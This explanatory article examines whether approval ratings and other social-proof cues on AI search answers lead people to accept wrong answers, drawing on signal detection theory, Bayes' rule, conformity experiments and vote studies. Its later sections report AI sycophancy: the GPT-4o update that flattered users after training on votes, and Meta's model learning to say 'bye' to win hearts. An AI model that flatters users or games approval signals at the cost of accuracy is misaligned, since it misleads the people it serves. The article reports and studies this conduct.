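# Social-proof cues on AI-generated answers and overreliance on AI search

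## Endorsed AI answers and the measurement of overreliance

A social-proof cue is a visible sign that other people approve of, use or agree with something, such as a star rating, a download count or a friend's recommendation. Such cues can also accompany AI-generated answers, and the worry is that they lead people to accept those answers whether or not they are right.

Suppose someone with a flight booked asks a search engine whether a passport with four months left on it is enough for the trip. The search engine shows a paragraph above the usual links, written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paragraph says the passport is fine, and a line below it reads "87% of users found this helpful". The traveller reads both, closes the page and goes to pack.

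If the paragraph is right, the traveller has saved ten minutes on an embassy's website, but if it is wrong, the airline will refuse boarding. Nothing on the screen shows whether it is right, and the argument depends on whether the traveller would have checked without the 87% figure. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) put lines with nearly this wording under Google's AI answers, and they write that generative search engines often show such figures.

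AI search, meaning a search engine or chatbot that answers queries with text written by a language model, has a very large audience. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in May 2026 that AI Overviews, the summaries on Google's results pages, had over 2.5 billion monthly users by the company's own count. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults surveyed in August 2026 come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though some of that rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. These figures cover AI answers in general, and the surveys did not ask how many of the answers carried a social-proof cue.

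### Kinds of cue

The 87% line is an approval rating, which gives the number or share of users who liked an answer or found it helpful. A usage cue gives the number of other people who use a system or follow its advice. Pichai's 2.5 billion would become a usage cue if Google printed it beside a summary. A third cue is a peer's agreement, as when a colleague who has made the same trip reads the AI's answer and says it sounds right.

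Social-proof cues differ in diagnosticity, which is how much a cue tells a user about accuracy, measured by how much more often it appears on right answers than on wrong ones. An approval rating usually belongs to one answer, so it could in principle be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A usage figure for a whole system has no diagnosticity in this sense, because the same figure appears beside every answer, though it may still be a reason to prefer that system to another. A peer's agreement tells a user a good deal about accuracy if the peer worked out the answer independently, but very little if the peer read the same AI summary.

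Unlike social proof, an expert endorsement such as "Checked by a consular officer" is persuasive because of who did the checking, so one officer is enough. A citation differs from both because it points to evidence the reader can look at. The traveller can click through to the embassy's page, but the 87% figure has no source to open.

In practice these distinctions overlap. A reader who sees a row of links and opens none of them is treating the links as a mark of approval. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) borrows from older research on websites a distinction between content cues, which are in the information itself, and contextual cues, which surround it, such as the source's name, the links and the number of "likes". Unopened links and approval ratings are both contextual cues. The paper connects signs of other users' endorsement with the bandwagon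 heuristic, the mental shortcut "if many others think it is good, it is good". According to the psychological theories it draws on, people rely on such shortcuts when they lack the motivation or the ability to study the content. The traveller has little motivation because they still have to pack, and little ability because they don't know the passport rules.

These distinctions also matter when interpreting experiments. If people accept an answer more often when a study labels it "recommended by 500 doctors", the increase could be due to the number of endorsers or to the fact that they are doctors.

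### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an answer or a system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, asking people to rate how accurate, believable or trustworthy the answer or system seems, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. Acceptance is the behaviour of adopting an AI answer as one's own answer or decision.

Overreliance is accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI answers that are right. Some definitions of overreliance, such as the one in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), also include handing a task to a system when doing so is undesirable, but only the acceptance of wrong outputs can be counted answer by answer. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence, is one possible cause of overreliance. Discernment is how well a person tells right AI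 answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept AI answers in general.

A rise in trust does not by itself show overreliance. Suppose the 87% line lifts the average trust score from 4 to 5. People may trust an answer more and still check it. They may also depend on a system they do not much trust because they have nothing better, a case that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) raises in its review of how researchers measure reliance on AI. If the extra trust does lead people to accept more answers, whether this is overreliance depends on which answers they are accepting. If they are accepting right answers that they used to reject, the cue has helped by reducing underreliance.

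Several behavioural measures have the same weakness. The agreement fraction, which is the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the AI's, rises whether people follow good advice or bad advice. The accuracy of final decisions is a better measure, but it doesn't distinguish overreliance (following bad advice) from underreliance (rejecting good advice). Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Sixteen of these reported decision accuracy, thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. So even in the more careful part of this literature, readers often get a measure of one error without the other.

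### The test the question needs

To test whether a cue causes overreliance, an experimenter has to vary both whether the cue appears and whether the AI answer is right. Participants get questions whose true answers the experimenter knows. Some of the AI answers are right and some are wrong, and the cue appears on a random half of each group. The experimenter then measures the acceptance rate for each of the four combinations.

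If a social-proof cue raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, it has made people more willing to accept any answer. If it raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones, it has improved discernment. An experiment that uses only right answers cannot detect overreliance, while one that uses only wrong answers can detect it but will miss any benefit from greater acceptance of right answers.

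In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this design to test features other than social-proof cues. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and decreased reliance on wrong ones. If the experiment had used only right answers, explanations would have looked better than sources.

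Assigning the cue to answers at random isolates its effect, because the cue then carries no information about accuracy. Real ratings may carry some, in which case following them is partly sensible. A randomized test therefore shows how strongly people respond to an approval rating, but the net effect in a real product also depends on how well the ratings there indicate accuracy.

Researchers must also choose whether to record people's own answers before showing them the AI's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so. This allows a stricter count of overreliance, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. If the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and switching to the AI's is overreliance. If the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping their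 answer is incorrect self-reliance. The scheme leaves out people who were wrong from the start and agreed with a wrong AI, because the AI did not change their minds. The older, looser approach counts them as over-relying because they ended up with the AI's wrong answer.

The looser count seems to fit AI search better. The traveller searched because they had no answer yet, so they had no first answer to abandon. The main objection to the looser count is that it attributes to the AI mistakes people would have made anyway. A comparison group without the cue mostly answers this objection, because both groups contain about equal numbers of people who would have got the question wrong on their own, and these cancel out when the groups are compared.

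The choice affects which figures can be compared. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found overreliance in 1.7% of the cases in which the human players were initially right. This figure isn't directly comparable to one from an experiment in which people accept, say, 40% of wrong answers, because that 40% would be a share of all wrong AI answers.

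### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can move together. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, splits this movement into its parts. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon et al., 2025) uses the theory to study belief in true and false statements, and the same terms apply directly to AI answers. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. Rejecting a right answer is a miss, and rejecting a wrong one is a correct rejection.

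Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The formulas assume that every answer seems more or less believable to the reader. Right answers seem more believable on average than wrong ones, but the two sets overlap, and the theory treats them as two bell curves of equal width. The reader accepts any answer above some threshold of believability. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to the decisions of language models, describes d′ as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and c as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. So d′ measures discernment,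 and a reader with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means that the reader leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c towards rejecting them.

In a hypothetical example, people accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without a social-proof cue. With the cue, they accept 88% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
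|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 52% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Readiness to accept (c) | −0.29 | −0.61 |
| Correct decisions per 100, if 80 answers are right | 76 | 80 |
| Correct decisions per 100, if 50 answers are right | 70 | 68 |

For the first column, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. For the second, z(0.88) is 1.17 and z(0.52) is 0.05, which gives a d′ of 1.12 and a c of −0.61. Discernment is therefore almost unchanged, while the threshold is much lower. The difference between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 40 points to 36, which could be mistaken for a decline in people's ability to tell right from wrong. On the bell-curve model, it shrinks only because H was already high and had less room to rise.

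Whether this cue does harm depends on how often the answers are right. A decision is correct when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If 80 of 100 answers are right, people without the cue accept 64 of those and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for 76 correct decisions. With the cue, they accept 70.4 right answers and reject 9.6 wrong ones, for 80 correct decisions. They do better overall, even though they accept 10.4 wrong answers instead of 8. If only 50 of 100 answers are right, the cue lowers the number of correct decisions from 70 to 68. The break-even point is 60% right answers, because the cue raises acceptance of right answers by 8 percentage points and of wrong answers by 12.

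So overreliance can rise while decisions improve, and reporting only one of these facts is misleading. The total of correct decisions also doesn't distinguish people who judge the answers from people who accept them all. When 80% of the answers are right, a person who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80 out of 100, the same score people achieve with the cue.

The total also weights both errors equally, even though the traveller loses ten minutes by rejecting a right answer and the whole trip by accepting a wrong one. With 80% of the answers right, the cue in the example still does net harm if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

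The theory also gives the threshold that produces the most correct decisions, c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, where p is the share of answers that are right. For a reader with a d′ of 1.1, this threshold is 0 when half the answers are right and about −1.26 when 80% are. The cue shifts people's c from −0.29 to −0.61, which is further from the best threshold when half the answers are right but closer to it when 80% are.

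People's actual thresholds for acceptance seem to depend on whether they have already made up their minds. Hubeny and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people lean towards accepting information in general, as one might expect if most of what they come across is true. With AI advice, they can lean towards rejecting it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, indicating poor discernment and a marked reluctance to accept.

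A cue that made users of AI search more accepting might help them if they were similarly reluctant to accept AI advice, but there are reasons to doubt that they are. Berger and colleagues' rates cover only cases in which the person's own judgment differed from the AI's, and people who have already made a judgment have a reason to defend it. Most of the AI systems in the ten datasets also gave only a verdict or a probability, whereas AI search gives fluent paragraphs. The reluctance may well not carry over to people who search because they have no idea of the answer.

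Some experiments ask for a number instead of a yes or no, so participants can accept advice partially. The usual measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that they move, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Someone who first guesses 40, gets 60 from the AI and then answers 55 has a weight on advice of 0.75. The score is the same whether the true figure is 60 or 40, so weight on advice, like acceptance, shows overreliance only when experimenters report it separately for good and bad advice.

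## What approval ratings say about accuracy

An approval rating like the traveller's 87% comes from button clicks. The December 2024 version of Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* told users to click the thumbs-up ("Good overview") at the bottom of an AI Overview if they found it helpful, and the thumbs-down ("Bad overview") if they found it "unhelpful, inaccurate, biased, or otherwise problematic". Under these instructions, a thumbs-up means that a user found the overview helpful. A thumbs-down may mean that a user spotted an error, but it is counted with complaints about bias or unhelpfulness.

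### From click to display

Few people vote on AI answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message. If people voted on search answers at that rate, an answer would need about 15,000 readers to collect 15 votes. "87% of users found this helpful" could then mean that 13 of 15 voters approved, and the approval rate among all potential voters might plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 96%. The percentage would also leave out readers who didn't vote, although "of users" suggests that it includes them.

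Most votes on questions like this one are also cast before anyone has tested the answer, so they record how it seemed. The traveller can click the thumbs-up as soon as they have read the paragraph, but will only learn at the airport whether it was right. By then the answer is no longer on the screen, and few people would search for it again just to change a vote.

A language model may write a different paragraph each time someone asks the same question, so a company that wants enough votes to display may have to pool them across versions. A wrong version would then appear with votes that users gave to right ones. A rating for a whole topic could show the traveller that the system is good on travel documents but, like a usage figure, could not separate right answers from wrong ones. A rating for the whole product is even less specific. In May 2024 Google's *AI Overviews* reported that user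 feedback showed higher satisfaction with search results, and also acknowledged the "odd and erroneous overviews" people were sharing on social media. Both statements can be true, because a few bad answers among many good ones barely change an average.

Evidence on the last step, display, is patchy. Google's instructions describe the votes as feedback to the company, and the June 2026 version gives their purpose as improving AI Overviews for everyone. Google Cloud offers businesses a search widget with the same thumbs for their own sites, but the votes go to Google and the business cannot access them, so it could not show the total beside an answer. OpenAI and Meta have also described using votes internally, to train models and to compare new versions with old ones. Li and Aral describe public approval figures as common but name no product that shows them. It therefore remains unclear how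 common public display is on AI search answers, and the traveller's 87% line is better documented as something researchers have tested than as a feature of a particular search engine.

### What a rating should do to belief

If a search engine does display a high rating, how much more confident should the traveller be? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that an answer is right once a high rating has appeared on it:

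P(right | rating) = P(rating | right) × P(right) / P(rating)

P(rating | right) is the share of right answers that carry a high rating, and P(rating) is the share of all answers that do. The same formula holds with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing the first version by the second cancels P(rating) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(rating | right) / P(rating | wrong)

The prior odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, before anyone looks at the rating. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures the rating's diagnosticity.

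Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI-generated answers are right, and high ratings appear on 50% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 400 right answers and 80 wrong ones have high ratings, so a reader who sees a high rating should be 83% confident that the answer is right, up from 80%. If high ratings appear on 10% of the wrong answers instead, only 20 wrong answers have them, and confidence should rise to 95%.

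| Right answers with a high rating | Wrong answers with a high rating | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the rating is high | Belief if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 95% | 69% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 83% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 77% | 83% |

The bottom row describes any system in which wrong answers please people more than right ones do, so a high rating there is a reason for doubt.

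The calculation doesn't use the 87%, though it is easily mistaken for the chance that the answer is right. The traveller needs to know how often wrong answers get a similar rating, and the screen doesn't show this. The company could find out by checking a random sample of its answers against the facts and comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers.

### How votes lose information

Many weak votes can add up to strong evidence if the voters judge independently. If each voter approves of a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, a single approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten independent approvals have a combined ratio of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which raises the belief that the answer is right from 80% to 96%. If nine of the ten voters copied the first, their approvals add no evidence, and belief should rise only to 83%. Copying is a real possibility wherever people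 can see the score before they vote, since existing ratings pull later ones towards them.

Votes can also influence an approval rating in the same direction without voters seeing each other's votes. Ten travellers who don't know the passport rules may all find a paragraph convincing because it is fluent, in which case their agreement reflects its style more than its accuracy.

Self-selection is a different problem because it affects which opinions are counted. A reader who suspects that an answer is wrong may go to another source without voting, while a satisfied reader leaves a thumbs-up. The wrong answer then gets a better rating than it would if every reader voted. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and that users often gave them as a friendly way to end a chat. Reading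 a heart there as a judgment of factual accuracy would therefore be a mistake.

Fake votes make ratings less informative by giving answers high ratings regardless of merit. The better rating system in the table gives high ratings to 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If paid voters obtained high ratings for 30% of the remaining answers in each group, those shares would rise to 65% and 37%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 5 to about 1.8, and the probability that a highly rated answer is right would fall from 95% to 88%. The effect would be worse if the people paying for votes had more to gain from wrong answers, as the seller of a bad product would from an AI answer that recommends it.

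### What people approve of

All of this assumes that a person voting honestly is at least somewhat more likely to vote for a right answer than a wrong one. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users, flatter them or affirm what they have done, gives some reason to doubt this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an affirming or disapproving chatbot. Participants rated the affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced they had been right, and many described the affirming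 chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

The study asked about personal conduct, used a forum's verdict as a proxy for the truth, and had no neutral reply to compare with the other two. A question about passports leaves less room for flattery, but the traveller still hopes to hear "your passport is fine" so that they can carry on preparing for the trip. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome went their way.

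In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern with a more neutral comparison. They tested four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. On plain knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one version. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the uninstructed version.

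The study shows that the most reliable version of a chatbot can have the worst ratings, so a buyer who compared the four versions by satisfaction would have avoided the most accurate one. It doesn't show that people mark down accurate answers, because the accuracy scores came from factual tests and the ratings came from discussions of opinion. The accuracy-first version may also have lost points for its tone.

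To see whether users notice bad help, researchers need to measure ratings and results on the same task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to repair faulty machine-learning programs, once with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. Participants achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet participants did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness or reliability.

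Twenty-four people are too few to rule out a modest difference in ratings, and participants did sense that they had improved more with the correcting chatbot. The interviews help explain why this barely affected their opinion of the chatbots. Half of the participants noticed no difference between the two. Some blamed their poor results on their own badly worded questions, and users who do that have no reason to click the thumbs-down.

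People like agreement only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people saw replies to personal and workplace conflicts, with the replies ranging from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell again as the praise became heavy. Naveed and Fain's results fit this, since users rated neither sycophantic version significantly above the uninstructed one. Ratings may well filter out crude flattery, but they are less likely to filter out a wrong answer that is polite and moderately encouraging, which a language model can easily produce.

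### Training on approval

The companies that collect votes also use them to train later models. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

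OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that users' votes can favour agreeable responses. It believed that the new signal based on these votes, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and also listed changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data as possible contributors. The account does not establish how much of the problem the votes caused on their own.

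The episode does show approval failing in a second role, as a test before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, whose votes and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". If training has pushed a model towards whatever wins votes, a test that counts votes is unlikely to reveal the problem.

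Meta's experiment with hearts isolates the effect of approval better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight a predicted heart carried. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% but lowered helpfulness scores by 4%, while a heavy weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The helpfulness scores came from a separate model trained on expert judgments. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the heavily weighted version learned to use the word in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, sometimes while the user was still trying to talk.

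Han and colleagues also found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so approval was some evidence of quality. Problems arose when the model was trained hard to win approval. The same could happen with any rating a search engine displays. If a company measures how well ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones, then trains the next model to get high ratings, the new model may get them on wrong answers too. The old likelihood ratio would then overstate how strongly a high rating indicates a right answer.

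### When user feedback and crowds track accuracy

Complaints may be more informative than praise. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company can learn what it was from written objections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 objections that users had made during real conversations and asked two language models to revise the disputed answers with and without seeing the objection. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% with it and 26% without. Another model judged the revisions, and its verdicts on these conversations agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. Agreement was much better in a second test, in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves and the larger model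 fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without.

Before choosing these cases, the researchers had a model set aside objections that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan when the user hadn't asked for that. Only 48% of the objections remained. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes with no explanation, so a displayed total mixes reports of error with matters of taste, and other readers cannot separate them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that even training on the content of users' written feedback had mixed results, improving a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

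The best case for pooled judgments comes from crowd fact-checking, in which ordinary people rate whether news stories are true. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) describes two studies with different results. In the first, by Allen and colleagues, small, politically balanced groups of Americans read only the headline and opening sentence of each article, and they agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals agreed with one another. In the second, which Sanderson and Tucker worked on, about 90 people judged each of 135 popular articles from low-quality sources within three days of publication. A crowd's majority view matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched it 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining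 the answers reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that professionals reached on the same articles.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest that the choice of articles explains much of the gap. Allen and colleagues used both mainstream and low-quality sources, and many of the stories were months or years old, so the truth about them was well established. A new AI answer on an obscure point looks more like the second study's material, because voters have little to judge it by except how plausible it sounds.

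Both studies also had two advantages over a thumbs-up button. The researchers chose the raters, so satisfied readers could not dominate the count, and they asked about truth instead of helpfulness. A search engine could copy some of this by asking a random sample of users whether an answer was accurate, ideally after they have had time to find out.

Political balance alone was not enough in the second study, where balanced groups also stayed below 63%. A stricter rule would count an approval only when people who usually disagree both give it. In principle, this should raise the likelihood ratio on divisive questions, because a false claim that appeals to one side could no longer get a high rating from that side alone. The rule would help less with the passport question, because left-wing and right-wing travellers are likely to be equally ignorant of the answer.

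## How people respond to the approval of others

A rating that is a poor guide to accuracy can mislead only people who respond to it. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with others, which Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's judgments as evidence about reality, as when a traveller follows a colleague's advice because the colleague made the same trip last month. Under normative influence, a person tries to meet other people's expectations and may say things they don't believe, as when the traveller nods along to avoid an argument.

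### Asch's lines and the anonymous screen

The best-known experiments on conformity mixed the two. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) put a student in a room with six to eight others and asked each to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds, while people judging alone get this task wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group, while some did nearly every time.

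In interviews afterwards, some of the students who yielded said they had quickly concluded that the group was right, which is an example of informational influence. Others said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results, or had taken their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by repeating the task with 101 students. Some students sat face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, where each pressed a button and watched lights that supposedly showed three other people's choices. Every student went through 24 rounds in which the other three answers were wrong.

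| Situation | Average errors in the group's direction, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, in a team competing for theatre tickets | 12.47 |

Team membership doubled the errors, so normative influence can be strong. But most of the errors remained when students were anonymous and had no team, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed at least partly to informational influence. These students probably still felt some normative pressure, because many didn't realise that the others couldn't identify them.

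The traveller reading "87% of users found this helpful" is more anonymous than any of these students. Nobody will know whether they believed the paragraph, and they have no standing with the 87% to protect. The rating's influence on them is therefore mainly informational: they treat it as evidence, and may give it too much weight. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that a measuring or computing machine could influence a person in essentially the same way. In AI search, the paragraph has that kind of influence, and the rating adds to it.

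Other results suggest that the traveller is easier to influence than Asch's students were. Deutsch and Gerard's students made more errors when the lines were taken away before anyone answered, and far fewer when they had written down their own answer first. The traveller has no line to look at and no answer of their own. But Deutsch and Gerard also argued, without data, that people who think a question is equally hard for everyone have no reason to trust others' judgment over their own. A traveller who wondered how much the other users knew about passports might heavily discount the 87%.

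Asch also varied the size of the group. Students gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger groups had little further effect, and 15 opponents produced 31.2%. If ratings work the same way, readers may respond to 15 voters much as they would to 15,000, though results from a classroom may not apply to a screen. Dissent mattered more than group size. One partner who gave the right answers cut errors by three quarters, and even a partner who was further from the truth than the group cut the error rate to 9%. An 87% rating implies that 13% of voters disagreed, but it doesn't show what they objected to. A visible comment from someone who was refused boarding might well do more to make readers reconsider.

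Asch's subjects were all white male students, according to his fuller report, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). The textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* (Macmillan) reports that later repetitions found somewhat less conformity in North America and some variation between cultures, but considerable conformity everywhere.

### How rational people copy an error

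Many of the students who went along with Asch's groups suspected that the others were just copying the first speaker. Copying can be a reasonable choice for each person and still lead a whole crowd to the wrong conclusion. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which people who have seen others' earlier choices do best to copy them, regardless of their own information.

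Suppose an AI answer is wrong, but readers start out thinking it equally likely to be right or wrong. They vote on it one at a time, and each sees all the earlier votes. Each reader also has a private clue, such as a half-remembered line from a guidebook, that is right two times in three. A clue in the answer's favour therefore doubles the odds that the answer is right, and a clue against it halves them. Readers approve if the odds favour the answer, disapprove if the odds are against it, and follow their own clue if the odds are even.

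1. The first reader happens to have a misleading clue. The odds are 2 to 1 that the answer is right, so she approves.
2. The second reader infers from her vote that her clue was favourable. His own clue is also misleading, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and he approves. With an unfavourable clue he would have faced even odds and disapproved, so his vote reveals his clue.
3. The third reader has a sound clue that the answer is wrong. It only cuts the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so she approves anyway.
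4. The fourth reader knows that the third would have approved with either clue, so her vote tells him nothing. He faces the same choice as she did and approves, as does everyone after him.

After 100 votes, the answer has a 100% approval rating based on two misleading clues. If the same 100 people had voted without seeing each other's votes, about 33 would have approved.

This doesn't happen every time. The first two clues are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both sound with probability 4/9. If they conflict, they cancel out and the process starts again. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong verdict one time in five. A reader deciding alone is wrong one time in three, while a majority vote of 101 readers who couldn't see each other's verdicts would be wrong less than once in a thousand. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024),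 a review of three decades of this research, describes cascades as completely blocking learning. In the example, the clues of the third reader and everyone after her never affect the count.

A perfectly rational reader would still not be overconfident, because she would work out that 100 approvals reflected only two clues and put the chance that the answer was right at 80%. A reader who treated the approvals as independent would be almost certain that it was right, and so more likely to skip checking. The consensus is also fragile because so little evidence supports it. A public correction that was four times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one would return the odds to even, and the next reader would follow their own clue again.

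The model leaves out much of what happens with real ratings. Most readers of AI answers never vote, some vote to be friendly, and a percentage doesn't show the order of the votes. The theory shows that copying could make a rating unreliable even if everyone acted sensibly, but experiments are needed to find out whether people do copy earlier votes.

### Planted votes

A comment with a high score may keep attracting approval simply because it is good. To isolate the effect of the score, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, planted votes at random on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, each of 101,281 comments began with one planted upvote, one planted downvote or no planted vote.

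The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 viewers would have upvoted an untouched comment, about 13 would have upvoted one with a planted upvote. The advantage persisted, and final scores were 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes, but other users also added upvotes to correct them, and the two effects cancelled out.

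Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team followed the same users over time to check whether planted votes changed people's opinions or only attracted different voters. The planted votes attracted more voters, but the researchers found little sign that they favored people inclined to be positive. The proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

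The copying also depended on the subject. According to *How online ratings affect your judgment* (MIT News), it appeared in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody knows which of these subjects a passport question resembles. In the same article, Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested that the difference between upvotes and downvotes might reflect a generally positive mood on that one site.

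A larger set of experiments on Reddit itself gives some support to that doubt. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, planted votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average, while a downvote lowered them by 5%. An upvote did not significantly change the average score of comments, but a downvote lowered it by 37%, so users evidently did not vote the downvoted comments back up.

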